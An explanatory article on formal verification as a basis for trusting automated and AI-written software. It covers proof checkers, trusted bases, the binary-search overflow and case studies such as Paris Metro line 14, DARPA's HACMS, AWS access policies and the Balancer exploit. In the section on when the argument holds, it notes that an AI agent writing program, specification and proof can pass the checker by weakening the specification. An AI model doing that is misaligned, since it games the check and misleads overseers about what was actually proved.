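# Formal verification as a basis for trust in AI-driven and automated systems

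## What does a machine-checked proof about a system establish?

Formal verification means proving that software or hardware meets a written statement of what it must do, with a computer checking the proof. A test runs the system on some inputs, while a proof covers every input that the mathematical description of the system allows. Tony Hoare, Edsger Dijkstra and other computer scientists developed logical methods for reasoning about programs from the 1960s on, and the first proof-checking programs date from the same decade. Writing the proofs took so much expert labour that the method stayed confined to a few areas where faults have serious consequences; *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) lists kernels, compilers, cryptography and authorization systems.

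AI systems now write many machine-checked proofs, which has revived interest in the fact that people can rely on such a proof without trusting its author. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) sketches a future in which an AI writes a program together with its proof, and the user has to trust only the specification and the proof checker. But the user also has to trust the mathematical model of the machine on which the proof rests, and that model can be wrong.

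### Model, specification, proof and checker

A theorem can only be about mathematical objects, so verification begins by replacing the real system with a model. For software, the model rests on a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what a language's programs or a processor's instructions do. Somebody has to choose that definition, and the field has dozens of incompatible ones for the C language, computer memory and concurrency, according to *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, an essay from Galois, a company that works on verification.

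The specification states precisely what the system must do or must never do. It can be modest (the program never reads memory outside its own arrays) or demanding (the program computes exactly the function that a cryptographic standard defines). "Correct" means only that the system conforms to this specification, as Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) stresses, whereas in ordinary speech a correct program has no bugs of any kind. Specifications usually begin as English prose or existing code, and using AI to translate them into formal statements is called autoformalization.

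How much a verified program guarantees therefore depends on which properties have been proved. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) distinguishes three levels of guarantee. The weakest is that the program never uses data before setting it. The next is the absence of run-time errors such as overflows and out-of-bounds reads. The strongest is functional correctness, meaning that the program computes what its specification describes. In Philipp's collection of security software, X25519, a method for agreeing on a secret key, has a proof of functional correctness. The proofs for the newer post-quantum schemes establish only the absence of run-time errors.

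A proof is a chain of steps that leads from axioms and definitions to the claim that the model meets the specification. For a sizeable program, tools break that claim into many small logical conditions, called proof obligations; Philipp's 77,700 lines of code produced 49,280 of them. A program called the checker accepts a proof only if each step obeys the rules of the logic. People or AI can write proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, where a small core called the kernel does the checking. Soundness bugs, which are faults that let a checker accept a false statement, occasionally turn up.

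Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A checker compares each step with a fixed set of rules. Finding the steps means searching an unlimited space, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. The proof of seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system), took about twenty person-years and 200,000 lines to write. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* calls checking it "an easy problem for computers".

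This is why it hardly matters who or what wrote a proof. In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) describe a project in which an AI agent proved that test programs for open-source libraries never crash. A typical proof ran to about 600,000 lines of Rocq. They say that essentially none of it needs a human reader, provided that the theorem's statement, the model and the checker are sound.

### What a proof adds to a test

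Tests can miss a fault because nobody tries the input that triggers it, or because a test runs the faulty step and still passes. The second happens in the tutorial for Kani, a verification tool for the Rust language, where a function written without Rust's usual bounds checks can read one place past the end of an array. Random tests ran the bad read and passed, because reading stray memory does not always crash a program. Kani analysed the same function mathematically and produced a failing case, an array of 2,464 entries with an index of 2,463.

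Testing, though, has the advantage of running the real program, through the real compiler, on a real chip. A proof covers all executions, but only "within a given semantic model", as *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) puts it. The proof doesn't cover anything the model omits, and such a gap can arise even in a single line of arithmetic.

### One line of code under two models

Binary search is the standard way to find an entry in a sorted list. The program keeps two positions, lo and hi, and the entry must lie between them. It looks at the entry halfway between them, discards one half of the range, and repeats. The halfway position is (lo + hi)/2, rounded down.

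Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* included a binary search program with a proof and tests. About two decades later, Bloch (2006) reported a bug in it in *Extra, Extra*. The version Bloch wrote for the Java standard library had the same bug, which was there for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

A sensible specification for the halfway line is that, whenever 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, the result m is the average of the two, rounded down. In symbols:

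2m ≤ lo + hi < 2m + 2

It follows that m lies between lo and hi, so the search stays inside the array. For ideal integers, which have no maximum value, the proof is immediate because halving the sum and rounding down gives exactly the value the formula specifies.

Computers mostly use integers of a fixed size instead. A signed 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If lo is 1,500,000,000 and hi is 2,000,000,000, both fit, and so does their average, but their sum of 3,500,000,000 does not. In Java, the sum wraps around to 3,500,000,000 − 2³² = −794,967,296, and half of that is −397,483,648. The program then tries to read a negative position in the array and stops with an error. The C standard does not define what happens after such an overflow, so the program may do anything.

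Bloch fixed this by computing lo + (hi − lo)/2 instead. With the same numbers, the difference is 500,000,000, half of that is 250,000,000, and the midpoint is 1,750,000,000. In general, since 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, the difference hi − lo lies between 0 and hi, so it fits in 32 bits. Adding half of it to lo gives at most hi, which also fits. No step overflows, so the machine's result matches ideal arithmetic, in which the old and new formulas give the same number.

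| Formula | Ideal integers | Signed 32-bit integers |
|---|---|---|
| (lo + hi)/2 | Proof goes through | False: the numbers above refute it |
| lo + (hi − lo)/2 | Proof goes through | Proof goes through, given 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi |

Testing every case is impractical even for this one line. There are about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs with 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, and a machine that tested a billion of them each second would need about 73 years. Testing the search as a whole did not reveal the fault either, because it appears only in arrays of about a billion entries or more, which nobody had in the 1980s.

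An SMT solver, a tool that automatically decides whether logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied, can check the midpoint calculation without trying the pairs one by one. It is given a formula that describes a violation, in this case values with 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi for which the sum overflows. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds in every case. The documentation for SBV, a Haskell library that passes such formulas to a solver, includes the midpoint calculation as an example. For the old calculation, the solver returns lo = hi = 2,147,483,647, where the computed midpoint is −1. For the repaired one, it finds no overflow and proves that the result agrees with the same calculation in 64-bit numbers.

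The repair can also overflow without the condition 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi. If lo is −2,000,000,000 and hi is 2,000,000,000, the difference hi − lo is too large for 32 bits. The specification also needs a decision about arithmetic, because a tool that evaluated "lo + hi" inside it with 32-bit numbers would run into the overflow it was meant to rule out. AdaCore's *Overflow Modes*, from the guide to the SPARK language, describes a setting that keeps strict machine arithmetic for the program and uses unbounded arithmetic for the annotations.

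Bentley's proof holds for ideal integers. Bertrand Meyer, writing for Communications of the ACM, points out that Bentley had called the proof unfinished by some standards and had mentioned that "word overflow" still had to be ruled out. One can describe the episode as a proof of the wrong property or as a proof from a false assumption, and Computer Things allows both readings. Either way, a reader who knew only that the program came with a proof would have wrongly concluded that the program was correct.

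Neither midpoint proof covers the rest of the search. *Binary search in C annotated in ACSL*, by Marché and Filliâtre, also specifies what the search must return. If the program returns a position, the entry there must equal the value sought. If it returns −1, the value must be absent from the array, and only this second condition depends on the array being sorted. Neither condition limits the running time. If the line that computes the midpoint had to satisfy only the weaker requirement that m lie between lo and hi, a program that always chose lo would pass. It would still find the right answers, but it would check a billion entries one at a time where a real binary search needs about thirty steps.

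### Three kinds of tool

Verification tools differ in how much they do unaided and in what they require from the user.

A proof assistant requires the most work from its user. The user states a theorem and then builds the proof with commands called tactics, each of which turns the remaining goal into simpler ones until none are left. Some tactics do a lot of automatic search, but none needs to be trustworthy, because the kernel must still check whatever they produce. *Type Checking in Lean 4* gives this as the reason for keeping the kernel small and separate. In return, the user can state and prove almost anything. According to *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (2026), proof assistants can handle nearly all program-verification problems, while fully automatic provers work only in limited domains.

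Program verifiers such as Dafny, Verus and SPARK automate most of the proof. The user writes the program and annotates it with preconditions (what must hold when a procedure starts), postconditions (what must hold when it ends) and loop invariants (what stays true on every pass through a loop). The tool turns these into proof obligations and sends them to an SMT solver. *The Design of an Interactive Proof Mode for Dafny* (Ciobâcă and Mercas, 2025) explains that Dafny translates a program into an intermediate language, Boogie, which calls a solver, typically Z3.

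Loop invariants require insight from the user. One of Tan's examples is a Dafny program that adds the numbers from 1 to n, with the postcondition that the total s equals n(n + 1)/2. The solver cannot be expected to work out why this holds, so the user supplies the invariant that s equals i(i + 1)/2 after i passes and that i never exceeds n. The rest of the proof is routine. The invariant holds at the start because both sides are zero, and adding i + 1 preserves it. The loop ends when i reaches n, which gives the postcondition.

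These tools have a model built in, and it isn't always the same one. Dafny's ordinary integers are unbounded, so the old midpoint formula passes there, whereas SPARK uses machine integers and by default requires proof that the sum fits. When a solver can't find a proof, the user has to add an assertion or lemma to help it, or change tools. The solvers could not prove two facts in Philipp's project, one about byte indexing and one about rearranging an 8 × 8 block of bits, and an AI agent proved them in Isabelle.

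Model checkers need no proof from the user. Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis founded the field in 1981, and their *Turing Lecture* describes an algorithm that determines whether an abstract model of, for example, a chip design satisfies a formula about the order of events over time. If it does not, the algorithm produces an execution that leads to the fault. The user supplies the model and the formula, and often a size limit to keep the analysis manageable. The result covers only cases within that limit. Kani's array example considered only arrays of fewer than 4,096 entries. CBMC's *Proof assumptions*, from the training material for a similar tool for C, gives the hypothetical example of an analysis that finds no memory errors in network code when handling packets of up to 1,024 bytes. This would establish that the code is memory-safe for packets up to that size, but not for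 larger ones.

### The trusted base

A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) calls this base the main threat to the validity of a verification result, and holds that every proof about a real artifact has one. Lim and colleagues divide the trusted base of the AI-written library proofs into the theorem's statement, the models of the processor and operating system, and the proof checker and the computer that runs it.

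According to its reference manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody intended. This limit applies to every proof checker. Lean can, however, list every axiom on which a theorem depends, which exposes any gap that an author has filled with an unproved assumption.

Philipp's proofs concern SPARK source code, but the processor runs machine code from an unverified compiler, so a compiler bug could break a guarantee that holds for the source. Solver bugs are also a risk, because a program verifier usually accepts the solver's answer without checking it. seL4's developers consider the two solvers in their own toolchain to provide less assurance than the proof assistants.

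seL4's published list shows what the base of a real system looks like. The developers assume that about 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version are correct, that roughly 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the system in a proper initial state, and that the hardware works as the model predicts. On some processors they need not trust the compiler, because automatic tools verify its output. They regard the list as a strength, since a reviewer can examine a few specific items and skip many thousands of lines of code. That is fair, though the items are not all alike. The proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the model includes every channel through which information could escape, and the developers state outright that it does not; timing, for one, is missing.

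Anyone who builds on a proof also has to ensure that some of its assumptions hold. A verified component is a reusable piece of software or hardware with a machine-checked proof of stated properties. A prominent example is the seL4 microkernel, whose proof assumes that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. Anyone who adds such a device to a system has to verify its driver as well, or the proof no longer applies to that system.

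## Why would better proof tools let people automate more?

People can leave a machine to work unsupervised only if they can live with its mistakes or have a practical way to catch them. In skilled work, catching mistakes usually means that an expert has to read the output, which takes longer as the machine produces more. According to the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), AI agents can now write more code in an hour than human teams used to write in months, but the ability to verify that code has not kept pace. ARIA expects the same gap to open in parts of science, engineering and decision making.

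Better proof tools could let people automate more because they can rely on a machine-checked proof without trusting its producer, human or AI, or watching it work. For decades, proofs took so much work to write that this advantage mattered little in practice. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, people need to review only the specification, which can be much shorter than the program. A company could then let agents rewrite its software overnight and deploy each new version once the checker had accepted the proof. ARIA hopes that organisations will adopt autonomous control on this basis even in safety-critical fields.

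### Proof-carrying code

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) proposed that a program from an untrusted source should come with evidence that it is safe to run. The computer receiving the program could instead monitor it constantly as it runs, but that slows it down. It could also require a digital signature, but a signature only identifies the sender.

Under Necula's scheme, the receiver publishes a safety policy, such as a list of the memory areas a visiting program may read or change. The producer proves that the program obeys the policy and sends the proof along with the machine code. The receiver's own software then derives a logical formula from the code which, if true, guarantees that the program is safe to run. A simple program checks whether the enclosed proof proves that formula. If it does, the producer's program runs at full speed with no further supervision.

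The receiver does not have to trust the producer's compiler or the tool that found the proof. Altering the program on the way does not help an attacker either, because the receiver computes the formula from the altered version, and the old proof will normally fail. If the proof still fits, the altered program also obeys the policy.

Necula and Peter Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that run inside an operating system's kernel and pick out the network traffic an application needs. Their policy allowed a filter to read the packet and a small scratch area, and to write only to the scratch area. People had to agree on this policy only once, and a machine could then admit any number of filters.

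The policy was short because it placed few requirements on a program. A filter that selected the wrong packets would have passed, as long as it did not touch forbidden memory. Proving that a filter selects the right packets requires a specification of what "right" means, and a different kind of program needs a different specification. Current proposals go further than Necula's scheme because they would use proofs to replace much of the review of what a program does, as well as the check that it does no damage.

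### Kleppmann's prediction

The best-known recent version of the argument comes from the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann, who argued in *Prediction* (2025) that AI will bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He gave three reasons: verification is about to become vastly cheaper, AI-generated code creates a new need for it, and precise proof checking makes up for unreliable language models.

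For most systems, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would have removed them. Kleppmann estimates that the proof of seL4 took half a person-day per line of code, and guesses that a few hundred people in the world can do such work. In December 2025, language models were already fairly good at writing proofs, though an expert still had to guide them. Kleppmann expected full automation within a few years.

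Prices have fallen a long way since then, at least on some projects. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported that a tool built by a university researcher named Sun and colleagues completed a verification project on the protocol behind the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500. A similar task had earlier taken three specialists five months. In November 2026, Cade Metz reported in the New York Times that several companies, including the start-up &Truth, which Sun has joined, are building systems meant to do in hours or days what takes experts years.

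Even cheap proofs may cost more than developers are willing to pay. Kleppmann notes that users bear much of the cost of bugs, while developers bear the cost of preventing them. Suppose a program's bugs will do $1 million of damage and the developer will bear a tenth of it. A proof that removed those bugs would be worth up to $1 million in total, but a developer that considers only its own losses will not spend more than $100,000 on it.

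AI also makes unverified software riskier. Metz points out that leading AI systems can quickly find and exploit flaws in software, so a bug that nobody would have found in 2020 is now more likely to cost somebody money. As a second reason, Kleppmann cites the volume of AI-written code. Kleppmann would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handwritten code.

The third reason is that a language model's errors do little harm when it writes proofs. If the model invents a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes a 2026 ARIA call for projects on AI and cybersecurity that applied the same reasoning: "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". However, the checker will still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

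Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move to the specification, but sees this as progress because a specification is much quicker to write than a proof. AI could help by translating between formal and ordinary language, and Kleppmann considers the risk of this manageable. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, are more worried. According to Inc. Russia, they warn that developers who leave specifications to AI may get a false sense of security.

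Kleppmann imagines that people will eventually stop looking at AI-written code, just as programmers do not look at the machine code a compiler produces. The comparison is only partly right, because a compiler starts from a complete program that determines nearly everything the machine code has to do, while a specification may determine very little. If it requires only that a payment program never crash, the AI can write one that meets the specification but pays the wrong people.

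### What people still review

Some projects already divide the work as the argument predicts. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes five weeks in which one researcher used consumer AI subscriptions to direct a small group of agents. They produced application code, a verified compiler, a verified executive (the basic software that runs other programs) and a processor design, which was sent for manufacture. No human reviewed any of the proofs. The researcher focused on the statements the agents had to prove, the designs and the decisions between alternatives.

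The agents also relied on proofs when passing mathematical claims to each other. Each claim came with a proof that Lean's kernel had accepted, so the receiving agent could build on it without repeating the work. Hickey concludes that machine verification, a heavy extra burden for sixty years, is essential to productivity at AI speed. The project supports the weaker claim that one person can direct a good deal of work without reading the proofs. A single project can't show how much of the speed came from the proofs and how much from the agents being fast.

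Google DeepMind's verification of Signal's cryptographic code is a larger example. According to a Punjabi-language article from the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026), researchers and AI models turned the protocol's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents then wrote more than six million lines of Lean. The whole process took four weeks. At 200 lines an hour, a person would need 30,000 hours, or about 17 working years, to read that much. The agents also audited the proofs and marked parts that a human needed to look at again, so human review was not limited to the specifications.

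### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using made-up figures, that an AI writes a 50,000-line program and a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour. Reading the program takes 250 hours. If the program comes with a proof that it meets a 1,000-line specification, the reviewer can read the specification instead. Formal statements are dense, so the reviewer manages only 50 lines an hour, but still finishes in 20 hours.

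The gain depends on how long the specification is. At 12,500 lines it also takes 250 hours to read, and the proof saves no reading time at all. In general, let the program have C lines, which people read at a lines an hour, and the specification S lines, which they read at b lines an hour. The proof saves reading time if

S/b < C/a, which is the same as S/C < b/a.

With the rates above, b/a is 50/200, so the specification has to be less than a quarter as long as the program. If people could read only 10 lines of specification an hour, the limit would fall to a twentieth of the program's length, or 2,500 lines.

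| What the reviewer reads | Code | Specification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the code, no proof | 250 hours | none | 250 hours |
| A 1,000-line specification | none | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| A 12,500-line specification | none | 250 hours | 250 hours |
| A 1,000-line specification and 90% of the code | 225 hours | 20 hours | 245 hours |

The last row describes a proof that covers only part of what the reviewer cares about. If the specification requires only that the program stay within its own memory, somebody still has to read most of the code to find out whether the program does its job.

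Reading is also only part of the work. With the short specification, people have 230 hours left to write it, guide the AI and deal with failed proofs before they lose their advantage. At seL4's rate of half a person-day per line, proving 50,000 lines would take 25,000 person-days, or 200,000 hours. Human proof work would have to fall by a factor of almost 900 to fit into 230 hours. For ordinary software, then, AI has to do nearly all of the proof experts' work, because making them two or ten times faster isn't enough.

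The saving can be larger when a program changes but still serves the same purpose. Suppose an AI rewrites the whole program ten times, perhaps to make it faster or to move it to another language. Ten full reviews take 2,500 hours. Reviewing the specification still takes only 20 hours in total, because the people who approved it the first time do not have to read it again. Most updates, however, add features that need new specifications.

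### When the argument holds

The calculation depends on having a specification. Nobody can formally define what makes a letter persuasive or a screen pleasant to look at, so people will still have to judge these themselves. The argument is strongest where a short statement captures most of what matters, such as "no customer can read another customer's data".

It also requires that the specification cover the faults people would otherwise have looked for. Inc. Russia reports that Antithesis, a software-testing company headed by Will Wilson, spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found further defects in the verified code. Wilson adds that a proof does not protect against hardware failures or users' mistakes. A specification contains only what somebody thought of, and, as Metz writes, designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people start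 using an application.

Someone other than the code's producer has to control the specification. In Necula's scheme the receiver set the policy, so a dishonest producer could not loosen it. An AI agent that writes the program, the specification and the proof can pass the checker by weakening the specification. A person can prevent this by approving the specification once and then locking it, but only if the agent does not need to change it later.

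Proofs must also be quick to repeat, because a change to the code may break them. Apple has verified a library of cryptographic code, but Inc. Russia reports that Apple's specialists have to be cautious about updates because the audits take so long. If each new version has to wait months for approval, verification creates a new bottleneck in place of the one it removed.

The trusted base, which includes things like the proof checker and the model of the processor, needs review too. This review takes a lot of work, but many projects can share it. A company that verifies a hundred programs for the same chip does not need to review the chip's model a hundred times. Sharing therefore helps people who verify a lot of software more than those who want a single proof.

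Finally, proofs have to offer something that easier methods don't. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes four levels: the properties that should always hold, the specification of what a system does, the implementation that does it, and physical reality. The gap between each level and the next causes serious difficulty for formal methods. The speaker's testing library, Hypothesis, skips the specification. Its users write a property, and the library runs the real program on many generated inputs to check whether the property ever fails.

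This kind of testing can also spare people from reading code, without a proof. It may be enough for a program that sorts holiday photographs, where a rare failure does little harm. It is less reassuring for software that faces attackers, because they search for the rare input that the tests missed. The case for proof is strongest where one such input would do great harm and the property to be proved is easy to state.

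### The earlier debate about AI safety

People were debating the value of better proof tools before AI could write most of the proofs. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, describes proof assistants as not well developed and thinks improving them could be very valuable for cybersecurity and perhaps for AI safety. They might eventually help generate programs that solve parts of the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to do what people want. In 2020 it had also suggested using them to prove things about AI systems themselves. It based its profile of working on proof assistants on a shallow investigation, classes the career as "under-researched", and directs readers to objections.

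The main objection separates a design from its implementation. If researchers had a design for a safe AI system, they could show that it was sound with ordinary mathematics, written for human readers, which would take far less work than using a proof assistant. Formal verification would then establish that the code followed the design. But critics doubted that coding errors were how AI would become dangerous. If a programmer accidentally reversed a sign in the formula that rewards a system during training, the system would probably behave so badly that somebody would notice long before it became powerful. A badly designed system, however, could do harm even if its code had no errors.

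Defenders of proof assistants replied that mathematicians' proofs contain mistakes often enough to matter when the stakes are high, and that the tools were immature and might one day be quicker to use than pen and paper. Recent evidence supports them on speed. Metz reports that OpenAI's technology took less than a week to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, and describes Lean as the tool that lets AI solve such problems. The critics' claim that formal proof must take far more effort than ordinary mathematics was reasonable at the time but is now out of date.

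The objection about design remains even if proofs become faster. To prove that an AI system is safe, someone must first define "safe" in formal terms, and nobody knows how to do that for a system that can pursue almost any goal. A better prover can at most make it easier to test proposed definitions, for example by quickly showing that one of them permits something absurd.

The critics also doubted that companies would use the tools, and past experience supported that doubt. Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field, admitted in 1995 that researchers had wrongly expected programmers to welcome formal methods. He thought that most failures came from poor analysis of requirements or poor management, and that the world did not suffer much from the problem the research was meant to solve. AI-driven attacks have weakened the second point, but the first is still a reason to be careful with specifications.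 Kleppmann also suspects that culture will soon limit verification more than technology does.

Even the sceptics thought that formal verification could be useful for cybersecurity, which is the subject of ARIA's 2026 call. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes Keystone, a project funded by the call that aims to build verified software for running large language models. Several customers' queries may share one graphics processor, so a fault in this software could expose one customer's data to another or make the service unavailable to everyone. To prevent such faults, the developers need to state which data each customer may receive and what the service must do under load, but they don't need to define safe AI. An AI can then search for the proofs.

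## Which automated systems already rely on proofs?

Formally verified software already runs trains, controls who can read data in the cloud and holds large sums of users' money. These systems also had tests, reviewers and other safeguards, so having a proof doesn't show that the proof was why people handed the task to software.

### Paris Metro line 14

Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in 1998 without drivers. Software decides when its trains start, how fast they run and when they brake, so a fault could cause a collision. The operator, RATP, had promoted the B method, in which developers write a program and its proof together. They start from an abstract description of what the program must do and what it must never do, such as let two trains onto the same stretch of track. They then add detail in steps, proving at each step that the new version still obeys the previous one, until a tool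 can translate the result into ordinary code.

The developers of the software for Line 14 of the Paris Metro wrote more than 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada, a programming language often used in safety-critical systems. *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023) reports that nobody found a bug after the proofs, either in three rounds of validation and testing or in passenger service. *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) reports that the software was still in service after more than 25 years. Both papers come from CLEARSY, which makes and sells the B method's main tool. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) presented the project as a success soon after the line opened. Claude Hennebert of RATP was a little more reserved in 1998, saying that "the software was almost perfect the first time".

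This record is impressive, though much of it comes from people with a stake in the method. The proofs cover only the software, so they can't guarantee that a brake works or that a sensor reports the right position. The line also has platform doors and control-room staff.

Lille and Vancouver had driverless trains in the 1980s without proof, so driverless trains did not require it. Proof probably helped by leaving fewer faults for the tests to find, and the industry kept using it. When RATP automated line 1, where trains with and without drivers had to share the track for a time, Siemens again developed the control software in B. Even with proofs, RATP's project paid for people at CLEARSY to reread the B models and the Ada code critically.

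### Drones and helicopters under attack

The line 14 proofs were meant to rule out accidental faults. High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested whether proofs could also keep out attackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), a paper by the programme's managers, reports that at the start, professional hackers known as the Red Team had six weeks with each vehicle, its documents and its source code. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control.

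Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, ending up with about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They proved three things about the whole system:

- It is memory safe, which rules out a large class of common attacks.
- It discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- Any valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually gets a response from the motor controller.

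The third property does not cover messages that never arrive, so an enemy could still jam the radio. The Red Team got another six weeks with full access to the source code, and this time failed to break in.

The next trial was harder. Real vehicles contain a lot of software that nobody will ever verify, so the researchers added an ordinary Linux system with a camera application. The seL4 microkernel isolated this system from the code that communicated with the ground. Boeing set up its Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two people, similarly. The Red Team received full administrator rights inside the Linux part and could run any program there. It destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but could not escape from the Linux part or disturb the flight. On the helicopter, a safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

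In the last phase, the researchers added a verified geofence, a program that overrides other commands to keep the helicopter inside a set area. Malware could not make the helicopter leave that area, whether a maintenance worker loaded it or it came preinstalled on a camera.

Besides using proofs, the researchers replaced the processor, rewrote much of the code in a safer language, and made the quadcopter check who was sending it commands. The original quadcopter had no security at all. Nobody gave the Red Team a version with the same redesign but without the proofs, so the trials can't separate the effect of the proofs from that of the other changes. The case for proof is strongest in the Linux trial, because the hackers could try only so many programs in six weeks, while seL4's proof covers every program they might have run. That proof still depends on its assumptions. The programme assumed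 that the hardware was correct and, in the early trials, excluded attacks that needed physical access.

The evidence also comes from trials, and there is little public information about later operational use. DARPA says the tools have moved into parts of the US government and into defence and commercial industry. According to the *SMACCM* page of Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, DARPA chose HACMS in 2023 as its most impactful programme from ten years earlier.

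### Access to data at Amazon

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, write policies that determine who may do what with their data. A long policy can give strangers access without its author noticing. Amazon's tool Zelkova checks for this automatically. It translates the policy into a mathematical formula and passes the formula to SMT solvers, as Amazon Science's *Custom policy checks help democratize automated reasoning* explains.

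Write P(r) for "policy P allows request r". To find out whether outsiders can get in, the solver looks for a request r such that

P(r) is true and r comes from an outsider.

Whenever somebody changes the policy on a storage area in its S3 service, Amazon runs a check that can prove no outsider can get in. The Amazon Science piece *Neha Rungta's 2022 CAV keynote* describes how the change waits while solvers decide whether it would give the public unrestricted access.

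AWS later designed Cedar, a policy language for other companies' applications, so that solvers could analyse it easily. Solvers can also compare two Cedar policies P and Q by searching for a request that one allows and the other refuses. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing service. The old policy lets people view a photo if

they own it, or (it is an image file and not private).

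A developer splits the policy into shorter rules, which together allow viewing if

(they own it, or it is an image file) and it is not private.

The two policies look equivalent, but the new one locks people out of their own private photos. The tool reports that it is less permissive, so the developer can fix it before any user notices.

These answers are reliable only if the translation into formulas is correct. For Cedar, AWS proved in Lean that it is. AWS's confidence in Zelkova's translation is based on years of production use and heavy testing.

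Proof plays a smaller part in the program that enforces Cedar policies. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a readable 1,673-line model in Lean, with 5,714 lines of proofs. The production code is a separate 15,693-line Rust program, and nobody has proved that it matches the model. The team feeds millions of random policies and requests to both and compares the answers. Attempting the proofs exposed four bugs, and testing found 21 more. The team considered proving the Rust code directly, but judged that the available tools could not handle it.

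Amazon replaced the engine that enforces access policies across AWS with a formally verified one. The old engine, written in Java, had become risky to change because so many customers relied on its exact behaviour. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how Amazon spent four years writing the replacement in Dafny. The team proved that the new program meets its specification, and proved 52 facts about the specification itself, such as that a rule denying access always overrides one allowing it.

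None of this showed that the specification matched the old engine. To check, the team ran the new engine alongside the old one on live requests throughout 2023 and found several differences. One arose because the specification ignored milliseconds in dates and times, which the team had thought would never matter. They fixed each difference, and the eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests. Amazon switched to the new engine in 2024 without incident, and it was three times as fast as the old one. The compiler that turns the Dafny program into Java has not been proved correct, so the team relied on testing and on people reading the Java code.

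Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty* (2026) reports that this engine handles a billion calls a second and that Amazon's automated reasoning services together process billions of queries a day. Analysis of access policies alone had reached about a billion solver queries a day by 2022. The University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports that one solver, cvc5, now handles about a billion calls a day across its uses at Amazon. Cedar had about 1.17 million downloads by mid-2025.

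The policy checks depend most on proof, because people could not review so many policies and testing sample requests can't establish that no outsider will ever get in. A simpler automatic rule could refuse every policy that mentions the general public, but it would also block harmless ones, such as a policy that admits anyone on the company's own network. The new engine needed both proof and testing. The proofs let Amazon optimise the code safely, and the live comparison caught errors in what the team had set out to prove.

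### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds digital money and pays it out by fixed rules. Once it is running, its authors often cannot change it, and nobody approves individual payments. A small flaw can therefore lose a lot of money before anyone can react, which makes smart contracts an obvious candidate for proof.

Balancer is an exchange built from such contracts. Each of its pools holds several kinds of token, and people who deposit tokens receive shares in the pool. In 2022 the verification company Certora proved that, in a family of these pools, users' shares never add up to more than the pool's recorded total, and nobody can create new shares without adding assets to the pool. Together these properties rule out a simple form of theft, in which an attacker creates shares without depositing anything and exchanges them for other people's tokens.

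On 3 November 2025, an attacker emptied many of the pools anyway. *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) puts the loss at $128.64 million across six blockchain networks in under 30 minutes. CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* gives a total of about $130 million, with about $113 million lost by Balancer and the rest by two exchanges based on its code.

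The cause was a rounding error. When a trader asks for an amount of a token, the pool multiplies it by a scaling factor and then works out the price. The pool rounded the result of this multiplication down, so it charged too little. According to a comment in the code, the effect should be minimal, and normally it was. Suppose the factor is 1.1 and a trader withdraws 9 of a token's smallest units. The exact result is 9.9, but the pool calculates with 9, which is 9% too low. For a withdrawal of nine billion units, the error is still less than one unit and makes no practical difference.

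The attacker therefore had to make the pool very small first. Balancer let traders exchange shares for the pool's tokens before they had the shares, as long as they settled the debt by the end of the transaction. The attacker used this to drain the pool almost completely, made more than 65 tiny swaps that each cost the pool a little, and then bought the shares cheaply to settle the debt.

Both of Certora's theorems were true. Suppose, to simplify, that a pool has 1,000 shares and 1,000 coins, and underpriced swaps reduce the coins to 900. Users still hold no more than 1,000 shares, and nobody has created new ones. Both properties therefore hold, but each share has lost a tenth of its value.

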